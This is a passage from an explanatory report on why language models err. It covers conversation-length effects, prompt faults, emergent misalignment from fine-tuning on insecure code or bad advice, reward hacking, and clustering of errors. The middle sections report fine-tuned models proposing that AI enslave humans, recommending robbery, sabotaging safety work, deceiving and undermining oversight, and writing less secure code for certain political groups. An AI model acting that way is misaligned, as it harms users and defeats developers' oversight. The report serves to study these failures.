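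The tasks may explain the difference. Each turn in the arithmetic test required a new lookup, whereas a model retrying the same problem can reuse its failed draft. If so, reasoning would protect a new note on a new trial better than it would protect a revision of a bad one. A model's accuracy in clean conversations is also a poor guide to its accuracy once the context contains errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) finds little correlation between the two, and reports that errors can mislead even models that start out confident.

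A mistake in the conversation is less worrying if its correction is there too. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors, each made by an agent during one task, to see whether recovering from the first error helped with the second. Agents recovered from 76% of the later errors when both were of the same type, but from 48% when the types differed. This suggests that a conversation in which someone caught and fixed the risk figure is safer to continue than one in which nobody noticed the mistake, though the study measured recovery and doesn't show that the agents made fewer errors.

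A conversation can go wrong because it starts with too little information, even if the model makes no arithmetical or factual error early on. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems. They split each instruction into pieces, which a simulated user gave to the model one turn at a time. For example, the user might first ask how long someone would take to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mention that the person makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some melt.

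Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it whole. Models given all the pieces together as a list kept 95% of their performance, so the rewording did little harm. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Near-best results fell by 16%, while the gap between near-best and near-worst results on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too soon, and then rely on that answer when new information arrived.

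The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which gave them more room for unsupported assumptions. So reasoning can help a model ignore old errors in one kind of task without helping it handle instructions that arrive in pieces.

Translation was an exception. Two models translated documents about as well two sentences at a time as ten at once, probably because they could translate each part without revising the rest. If so, ten separate notes written in one conversation should suffer less than one note revised through a client's ten follow-up questions, at least until a mistake enters the conversation.

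Newer models still have the problem. Handa and Azad ran 1.5 million conversations with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and added a search system. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average, and inconsistency between runs rose by 47%. Their tasks differ from Laban's, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that models have improved. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next turn. Harder follow-up questions might explain some of that fall.

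Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. Restating the instructions in the old conversation helps less. GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the complete instruction at once and 59% when it received the same instruction in pieces. A final message restating all the pieces raised the lower score to 77%.

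Starting again also has drawbacks. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models often repeat a tool call that has just failed, mainly because the text of the failed call is still in their context. Clearing the conversation removes that text, but also the error message that explained what went wrong. A new session won't help either if the mistake has been saved elsewhere, such as in a spreadsheet that the model will read again. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) finds that erasing the record can make matters worse in that case.

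The team has reason to doubt the notes that came after the first bad one in the same conversation, including the note on bridge inspection. If the same request produces a correct note in a new session, the conversation probably caused the error.

### Instructions, tools and workflow

People often blame a model for faults in the prompts and software around it. Such a fault can affect everything that passes through the faulty component, whatever the subject. Anthropic described an example in its account of its spring 2026 problems. On 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, in most cases, 100 words in a final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and found that this one had hurt Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 equally. Users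 could therefore have avoided the fault by running Opus 4.6 without that prompt, but not by switching to Opus 4.7.

The company's other two changes differed in whom they affected and when. The lower default for reasoning lasted from 4 March to 7 April and affected people who kept the default setting. The bug in idle sessions lasted from 26 March to 10 April. During that time, someone who left a session open over lunch could have had trouble all afternoon while a colleague had none.

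A user with good records can sometimes detect this kind of change from outside. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm everything she reported.

Search tools can also introduce errors. Handa and Azad measured the 11.7% loss when their system searched with everything the user had said so far. The loss was 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. A follow-up such as "and what about the older patients?" makes a poor search query by itself, no matter how capable the model that reads the results is.

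Even the number of items in a request can affect whether a model succeeds. Chen and colleagues gave their sixteen models batches of items that every model had handled correctly one at a time, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. Success declined slightly at first, dropped noticeably above 200 items, and fell below 20% at 2,000. The number of items had more effect than the length of the text. GPT-5 had the best average across all batch sizes, at 82%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 60%.

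These scores may understate the models' accuracy on individual items, because one miscounted review can make the total wrong. If a model classified each item with 99.9% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all of 2,000 items right only 14% of the time. A team that pasted 2,000 trial results into one request might therefore get a wrong total even if the model misclassified very few of them. The team could still use the model for the same work in smaller batches.

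If the team's template caused the error, any note that used it for a trial reported as a ratio is suspect. The team could check by giving the same trials to the model without the template, and then to a different model with the template. If the error disappears in the first test and returns in the second, the template caused it.

### Why "topic-specific or architectural" is too coarse

Few of these causes fit either label.

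| Cause | Where the error rate rises | Sign to look for | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoding | Work that depends on letters, digits or exact strings, in any subject | Spacing out or respelling the text fixes the error | Architectural |
| Thin or stale training data | Subjects and dates that the training text covers poorly | Supplying a document fixes the error | Topic-specific |
| Training objective | Work where the right answer is unusual text, in any subject | Wrong answers look more ordinary than right ones | Architectural, but only loosely |
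| Serving fault | Some requests to certain models and platforms between certain dates | The same request succeeds at another time or on another platform | Neither |
| Conversation so far | Later replies in the same conversation, especially those that build on earlier ones | The same request succeeds in a new session | Neither |
| Instructions, tools and workflow | Everything that passes through the same prompt, tool or batch | The error disappears without that component and returns with another model | Neither |

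A fault need not be permanent, though the word "architectural" also suggests that it is. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), further training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 71.7% on instructions delivered in pieces, without a new network design. Among other things, the model learned to wait until it had enough information before answering.

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a deployment "patch" is a more useful unit than the topic. The paper defines a patch by the requests a system receives, its formats, users, sources, rules and standards for accepting an answer, its workflow length, and the period over which all of these stay the same. Answering medical questions from a curated library is one patch, and answering them from the open web is another. The paper assumes without proof that each patch has a limited set of recurring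 failures. Even so, its definition gives the team a practical reason to record more than a note's subject. If the medical notes came from a template that the economics notes never used, the error could appear only in medicine without having anything to do with what the model learned about medicine.

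## Failures that training spreads to unrelated topics

Fine-tuning on one subject can change how a model behaves on subjects that the training examples never mention. The model uses the same weights for every subject, so training it on medical examples may also change its answers about unemployment. If the training set consists of exaggerated medical notes, a model that exaggerates only in medicine gets the same score as one that exaggerates everywhere, so the examples don't keep the change within medicine.

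A toy model illustrates how a fault could spread. Suppose the chance of a bad answer depends on a score, *s*, with two parts. One part affects answers on every topic, and the other affects answers on only one topic.

*s* = shared part + topic part

chance of a bad answer = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

If *s* starts at −4 on every topic, 1.8% of answers are bad. Developers then train the model on bad coding answers until *s* for coding reaches 1.5 and 82% of its coding answers are bad. Standard training changes each part in proportion to its effect on the score, and both parts affect the coding score equally, so each rises by 2.75. The coding part doesn't affect other topics, but the shared part raises *s* to −1.25 on all of them, and 22% of those answers are now bad. If the developers had mixed in good answers on other topics, the shared part would have risen less, and most of the change would have been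 in the coding part.

Models seem to learn a broad change more easily than a narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that models learn to be harmful in general much more easily than to be harmful only on the training subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which control the size of the adjustments at each stage of training. No schedule did much less harm to the model's other answers while teaching it the advice as well as the others did.

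### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in detail. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its replies asked colleagues to include those words in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This did not look especially alarming to OpenAI at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures often enough that OpenAI investigated again.

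ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The prompt explained only part of the difference, so OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward for a nerdy style favoured the outputs with creatures.

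A third of the mentions came from outside Nerdy, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so the other personalities were less trustworthy than those figures alone might suggest. In samples OpenAI tracked during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with the prompt and without it. In the toy model, two small rates rise by the same factor when nearly all the change goes into the shared part. The absolute increases probably differed greatly. If goblins are mentioned 78 times as often under one prompt as elsewhere, doubling both rates adds 78 mentions there for every one it adds elsewhere.

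OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but its models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures. The company reuses some of its models' outputs as fine-tuning data, and it found many goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone knew the cause. Creature mentions increased again in GPT-5.5, even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, so a search for "goblin" would have missed part of the problem.

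OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. As a stopgap for GPT-5.5, it also added an instruction to the system prompt of Codex, its programming assistant, not to mention creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Researchers have deliberately produced more serious versions of this spread. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure solutions, in work first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model also gave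 misaligned answers (ones that conflict with human values or with what a model's developers intend) about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some of those answers suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Any further training might damage a model, so the result depends on comparisons with harmless training. Rao, Gong and colleagues note in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) that the matched control datasets in the original work did not produce the effect. OpenAI researchers ran a larger comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. In every area,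 GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either set of wrong answers, but not after training on the correct ones. When a user asked a version trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, the first item on its list was robbing a bank.

The test questions were ones that might elicit bad behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often such a model would misbehave on everyday requests.

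Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in the training data, making 25% of the answers wrong was enough to cause mild misalignment. For insecure code, it took 75%. This would matter if the team fine-tuned a new model on its own medical notes, since perhaps 30% of them contain an error. A misstated risk reduction may be a milder error than the bad advice in the experiment, but training on such errors could still affect more than how the new model states risks.

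Good training data may not prevent the effect entirely. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

### What the unrelated answers have in common

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable theme. They found the features that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones.

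One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including some who give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers rewards the model for making those answers more likely, and making such a character more prominent does this. It also makes everything else that character might say more likely. The character would correspond to the shared part of the toy model.

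Their experiments with rewards support this. When they rewarded o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for wrong answers in four areas, it too became misaligned in other areas. A reward is a single number and conveys very little about how to misbehave, so the model probably already had a general pattern of misbehaviour to draw on. Its reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" or some other character.

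Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful the closer a prompt was to the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way and measured each one's distance from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, so −0.73 is stronger than a typical layer would give, though they found the pattern in many layers. They reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil persona. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

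Changing the format of the training examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, training on bad medical advice caused internal changes very similar to those from bad financial advice but almost unrelated to those from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code changes from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

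Both groups' findings are consistent with a fault that spreads through something the topics share. The groups studied different models, and they disagree about whether one persona explains all of the spread. Li's results are more useful for deciding which outputs to check, because they suggest that the risk falls as prompts get further from the training examples. But this distance is measured in the network's internal representations, where prompts on different subjects can be close together.

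### Shared task or shared subject

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested subject and task separately. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) and created 4,100 training prompts for each of the twelve combinations. They fine-tuned a model on harmful answers from one combination, then tested it on all twelve.

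Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject, so a model trained on harmful medical advice was more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write harmful medical summaries. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both allow the model to tell the user what to do. Askin and colleagues repeated the experiment in an artificial language, where they could control how similar the subjects and tasks were, and again found that the task mattered more than the subject.

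So the team would have been wrong to suspect its medical notes and clear its economics notes based only on their subject. Its notes may also be less prone to this kind of fault than open-ended advice. Askin and colleagues found that models misbehaved more on prompts that left room for a coherent harmful answer, and a summary of a fixed text leaves little room for one.

A model can also inherit misalignment from another model. Askin and colleagues trained well-behaved models with misaligned models as teachers. The students became misaligned even when they wrote all the training text themselves and the teacher only scored each token. The prompts were harmless, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the students inherited, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most.

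Sometimes the spread is much narrower. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on answers that were appropriate in context. One set of answers recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, another recommended keeping and sharing research data, and a third described dangerous acts such as animals leaping from cliffs. Bakman and colleagues then asked the models about situations where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as choosing people for jobs by sex or sharing the personal data of an app's users. The results for Qwen3-8B were typical. The figures are the percentage of answers that a judging model rated misaligned.

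| Test questions | Before training | After animal breeding | After research data | After dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Privacy | 0.2% | 3.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| Physical safety | 6.3% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 17.0% |
| General misalignment | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Each training set did most of its damage in one area. A user who found the sexist hiring advice would probably call it a topic-specific failure and might look for sexist training data, but the cause was training on advice about livestock. The general misalignment questions would hardly have detected the problem. Adding good examples from the affected area to the training set reliably helped, but adding general safety examples did not, even at four times the size of the original set.

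### Rewards for cheating and rewards for honesty

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking's wider effects. The Anthropic researchers taught models about ways to cheat, then trained them in environments where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the cheating and the other misbehaviour had a common cause.

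The study also found a partial remedy, related to a technique called inoculation prompting. If developers tell a model during training to misbehave, it is less likely to misbehave later when nobody asks it to. So a model may learn different things from cheating when told to and from cheating on its own initiative, even if the outputs look the same.

Wang and colleagues saw a more limited effect when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more inclined to make up information and undermine oversight. A team that relied on the main test would have concluded that the cheating was confined to code.

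Good behaviour can also spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI gave two models the same training for 95% of the computing budget. For the other 5%, one model continued with standard data, while the other trained on health conversations and was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The second model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen of those improvements and one decline were statistically significant. On a test of cheating at impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, the second model scored 0.400 and the first scored 0.136.

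The rewards seem to have mattered more than the conversations. In a related experiment that covered many subjects, the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. Scores improved significantly on none of the ten evaluations they checked, compared with seven under the original rewards. The model trained with the original rewards refused more requests on alignment tests (23.9% against 13.2%), which could have raised its scores. But on questions that neither model refused, that model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. OpenAI trained these models and built many of the tests, so the results need independent confirmation.

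This gives only modest support to people who treat good work in one area as evidence about another. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared a range of OpenAI models on many alignment tests, the average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11. A model's honesty score may therefore be very weak evidence of how it handles, for instance, requests to cheat.

### Political subjects and insecure code

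In the cases so far, a fault that began in one kind of work appeared in others. A fault can also stay hidden in ordinary work until an unrelated subject comes up. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible example in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 and since superseded.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the system prompt to say whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It ran each task five times under each of 121 variations, for 30,250 prompts per model. It used another language model to check whether the code was secure. CrowdStrike compared the results with a human's assessment of 85 responses and found that this second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

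With no added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. When the system prompt included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the rise of 8.2 percentage points is a relative increase of 43%.

CrowdStrike sells security products and has a commercial interest in alarming results. In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that the company picked out an especially bad result. He notes that CrowdStrike gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet, and he assumes those rates were lower.

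His suspicion is reasonable, given that there were 120 variations with 250 runs each. If the true rate were 19% for all of them, any one variation would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 27.2%, but the chance that at least one of the 120 would reach it is about one in ten. CrowdStrike says that several subjects, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, made the code significantly less secure, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But without the rates for the other variations, nobody can tell whether the Tibet figure overstates the effect, or by how much.

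CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the difference. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and that the model may have learned to associate certain groups with negative behaviour in general, which CrowdStrike calls a possible case of emergent misalignment. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the program in its reasoning. CrowdStrike was running the model without any external filter, so the refusals show that training had affected its coding work, but it is still a guess that the same training also made the code less secure.

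Grouping this model's outputs by operation would have hidden the problem, because the coding tasks were the same in every condition. A company that tested the model only on ordinary coding tasks would have missed it too. CrowdStrike therefore recommends testing a coding assistant in the environment where people will use it.

### How much of the fault spreads

Faults usually appear less often in unrelated work than where they began. Betley's fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time but gave bad answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Goblins were also far rarer outside the Nerdy personality. Faults also affect some unrelated tasks more than others. Zhang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score could range from 73 on one question to 99 on another. Rao and colleagues found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful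 answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful requests hardly changed.

Training a model on bad examples from one topic sometimes makes it worse on others too. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice and measured how far its scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1. It lost 0.35 and 0.30 on two health tests, and 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 on three general alignment tests. The scales aren't strictly comparable, but the damage was about as serious outside medicine as within it. A second model, which had earlier been trained with rewards for good behaviour, lost 0.31 and 0.21 on the health tests but only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16 on the alignment tests. So the amount of damage that spreads seems to depend on the model's earlier training as well as on the bad examples. The comparison doesn't show whether rewarding good behaviour in particular made the difference, because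 the first model had no reward training at all.

Most of these experiments changed a model's habits or dispositions. Gaps in knowledge usually affect only the subjects they concern, but a disposition that spreads can also make answers on other subjects less accurate, because the model may give a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on bad advice in one area gave incorrect answers in others.

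The speed of recovery also suggests that the models had kept their knowledge. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the broad misalignment in Wang's insecure-code model, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. So few examples could hardly have replaced lost knowledge on many subjects. But recovery isn't always so quick. Rao and colleagues saw a model recover after 40 examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

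Recovery on other topics doesn't prove that the original fault is gone, either. After Wang's repairs, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model given secure code. Its answers to unrelated questions had improved more than its coding, where the fault began.

If training has given the team's model a preference for the more impressive of two figures, that preference could affect any note that offers such a choice, though probably at a lower rate outside medicine. If the ratio were the same as in the insecure-code experiment, a 30% error rate in medicine would imply about 7.5% elsewhere, which is between the 2% and 30% that the team considered in its first calculation.

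## Whether errors cluster by topic, by operation or at random

The fine-tuning experiments show how training can spread a fault, but not where a finished model's ordinary errors fall. Schneier and Sanders claim these errors are spread fairly evenly over a model's knowledge, so that it might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They also say the errors come at seemingly random times. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might make most of its mistakes in medicine but in different clinical notes each time it ran, or it might make the same few mistakes on every run, in unrelated subjects.

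They note in their own essay that models tend to repeat words that were common in their training text, for example by guessing "America" when the right answer is a more exotic place. This error is easy to predict, and it resembles the bias towards probable text that McCoy and colleagues measured in GPT-4.

### Whether some tasks attract more errors

If errors were spread evenly over tasks, a description of a task would not help predict how well a model does on it. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether such descriptions help in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each test, leaving out its name and the scores. GPT-5 then predicted each 0-to-100 score from the description alone. Its predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 points for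 results from 2025. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points, respectively.

GPT-5 may have remembered some of the published results, but it did about as well on those that appeared after its training data ended. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.69 for the earlier results and 0.62 for the later ones, so the descriptions accounted for at most a little under half of the variation in scores. Seven doctoral students who tried the same exercise on a small sample did only slightly better than guessing the average.

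These results are evidence that errors aren't spread evenly across tasks. They don't show that subject explains the differences, because the descriptions also covered the operation, the scoring method and details such as the number of possible answers. A model that guesses will score higher on a test with two options than on one with ten, even if both tests are about medicine.

### Kinds of error that recur

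Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model read about 7,000 wrong answers to find out what went wrong. The answers came from 83 models on 35 datasets covering medicine, mathematics, coding, tables and the use of software tools. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset.

For each failure, the labelling model received the question, a reference answer if there was one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It worked out what a correct answer required, checked the wrong answer against each requirement, and wrote a short label for the first major error. It then sorted the labels into broader categories, revising them as it processed more batches. This produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 kinds of error. The table gives the five most common and two others relevant to the medical notes.

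| Kind of error | Share of failures | Datasets affected (of 35) | Models affected (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a required element | 15.6% | 31 | 82 |
| Misreading the task | 11.5% | 27 | 70 |
| Logical reasoning | 9.1% | 25 | 56 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 21 | 56 |
| Computation | 8.5% | 22 | 54 |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 22 | 49 |
| Unit conversion | 1.8% | 12 | 23 |

The five most common kinds of failure make up 54% of the total. The unit conversion category includes mistakes with percentages, so the slip in the medical notes might belong there. Another analyst could call it a computation error or a misreading of the task.

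Most of these errors appear in datasets on very different subjects, which suggests that operations matter. The subject of a test can also be a poor guide to why a model failed it. For example, a model can get a physics question wrong through an arithmetic mistake even if it applies the physics correctly. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning and were more technical, such as miscounting or omitting something.

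But ErrorAtlas can't show whether errors follow operation or subject, because its categories exclude subjects by design. The labelling model was instructed to name abilities, for example "Factual Error" instead of "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". If a model knew no anatomy and was otherwise well informed, its failures would go into the same category as those of a model that got facts wrong everywhere.

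The researchers did find differences between subjects when they sorted the errors on one of the tests, MMLU-Pro. Mathematics and physics had similar mixtures of errors, but health had a disproportionate number of factual errors, even more than history. So the team might need to look for different mistakes in its medical notes than in its engineering notes. But it couldn't use these figures to decide which notes to check first, because the study covered only wrong answers and so doesn't show how often errors occur in each subject.

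The labels are also less stable than the table makes them look. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. Most differed only in scope or detail, but a quarter named a different error. When they rebuilt the list of categories with a smaller model and half the data, they recovered only about half of the original categories, including most of the common ones.

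### Failures that have neighbours

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, searched for failures instead of sampling them. Their program starts from existing test questions and has a language model write new ones, using web search and code to establish the right answers. Each new question either moves to a topic not yet covered or changes a detail, such as a name, in an earlier question. The program returns more often to areas where it has found failures.

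A program tested 12 models by following earlier failures to look for more. Across the models, failure rates rose as the search went deeper on four of the five sets of starting questions. This suggests that errors cluster rather than fall at random, although the later questions may simply have been harder. Because the program looks for failures, its error rates, which ranged from 31% to 90%, do not indicate how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

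Huang and colleagues then grouped the failures by similarity. They note that grouping by the question text alone tends to produce clusters by subject, which can put very different mistakes together, so they added a description of what the model got wrong. The choice of method affects what a user would conclude. The three bad medical notes would probably form a medical cluster under the first method, but the second might group them with an economics note that confused percentages with percentage points. The second method still uses the question text, so its clusters also partly reflect subject.

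The four models with reported cluster counts each had between 10 and 19 clusters, with an average of 11 to 14 failures per cluster. Across the five models reported, the share of failures that fit no cluster ranged from 32% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these failures may belong to patterns that a longer search would have revealed, but a user who found one error and looked for similar ones would often find none.

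Training on the failures provides some evidence that the clustered errors had common causes. Huang and colleagues retrained two models, and both improved on error-prone questions, with most of the gain coming from the first 150 to 200 examples. Performance on general tests stayed about the same. If the failures had been unrelated, training on so few examples should not have helped with the others.

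They also compared successive models from OpenAI and Mistral, and report that failures were widely scattered in the older models but formed fewer, tighter groups in the newer ones. The newer GPT models still had trouble with hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics. If the trend towards tighter groups is real, topic is becoming a better guide to errors, contrary to what Schneier and Sanders claimed in 2025. But the comparison relies heavily on a two-dimensional map of the failures, and such maps can make groups look tighter than they are.

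### The argument for a short local list

Arbuzov and colleagues use ErrorAtlas to argue for local reliability. They define a deployment patch as a kind of task together with its users, formats, sources and rules. They argue that the same failures recur within a patch often enough for a team to list them and fix the most common ones. For example, a tool that runs code can prevent many errors in arithmetic, counting and unit conversion. They accept that no finite list of fixes could cover everything people might ask of a model if new kinds of failure keep appearing that the existing fixes don't handle.

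They estimate how much a team would gain by fixing the *m* most common of *C* kinds of failure:

share of errors covered = ln *m* / ln *C*

With 17 kinds of error, the formula predicts that fixing five would cover 57% of errors and fixing ten would cover 81%. This fits the published ErrorAtlas counts well, which give 54% and 84%. However, ErrorAtlas combines 35 datasets, so the fit shows that a few broad labels cover most failures in a very mixed collection. The paper needs evidence from within a single deployment.

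Several steps in the argument are assumptions, as Arbuzov and colleagues say themselves. Besides assuming a limited list of failures within each patch, they call the coverage formula a planning approximation. They also put forward an "empirical postulate" that the number of known kinds grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures examined:

known kinds ≤ *A* + σ ln(failures examined)

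Here *A* and σ are constants for the patch. At the planning value of σ, 1.85, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures, since e^(5/1.85) is about 15. If this is right, a team would find the common problems quickly but hardly any of the rare ones.

To test the postulate, researchers would need to plot the number of kinds of error found against the number of failures examined in one patch. Arbuzov and colleagues know of no such plot for any list of language-model errors. They have only the lengths of finished lists, which depend on how finely the categories were divided. ErrorMap, for instance, was set to allow at most 25 categories at each level, so its list of 17 is weak evidence that there are few ways to fail.

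Their example from programming has a similar problem. They cite a finding that two error types, AssertionError and NameError, account for 86% of failures on a coding test. But an AssertionError usually means only that the program ran and failed a check, which could happen for many reasons. The argument for short local lists may still be right, and the team could test it by counting new kinds of error in its own notes.

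### Whether success on one test predicts success on another

If errors were confined to particular kinds of work, success on one kind would be a poor guide to another. *GLUE-X* (2022) tested language models from that period and found that those with higher overall scores on familiar data also tended to score higher overall on unfamiliar data. But the relationship was extremely weak on some individual tasks, including two that involved judging whether a pair of sentences or questions meant the same thing.

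In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of openly available models on a single collection of examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. At intervals during training, they tested each model on that collection and on seven others that posed the same problem differently. To remove the part that scores have in common, they used the score on the familiar collection to predict the score on each unfamiliar one, then recorded how far the real score was above or below the prediction. These differences would be correlated if a model that beat its prediction on one collection also tended to beat it on another.

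The experiment showed no general pattern. Results on the same two collections could be positively related in one model and negatively in another, and larger models were no more consistent. One model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment covered only one kind of task and models with up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models might transfer their skills more evenly.

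Researchers who find that scores on many tests rise together across models often summarise them with a general factor, a single number for each model's overall ability. A strong general factor is compatible with very uneven performance, because it describes differences between models, while unevenness is a difference between tasks within one model. A simple formula separates the two:

score = average for the task + model's general ability + remainder

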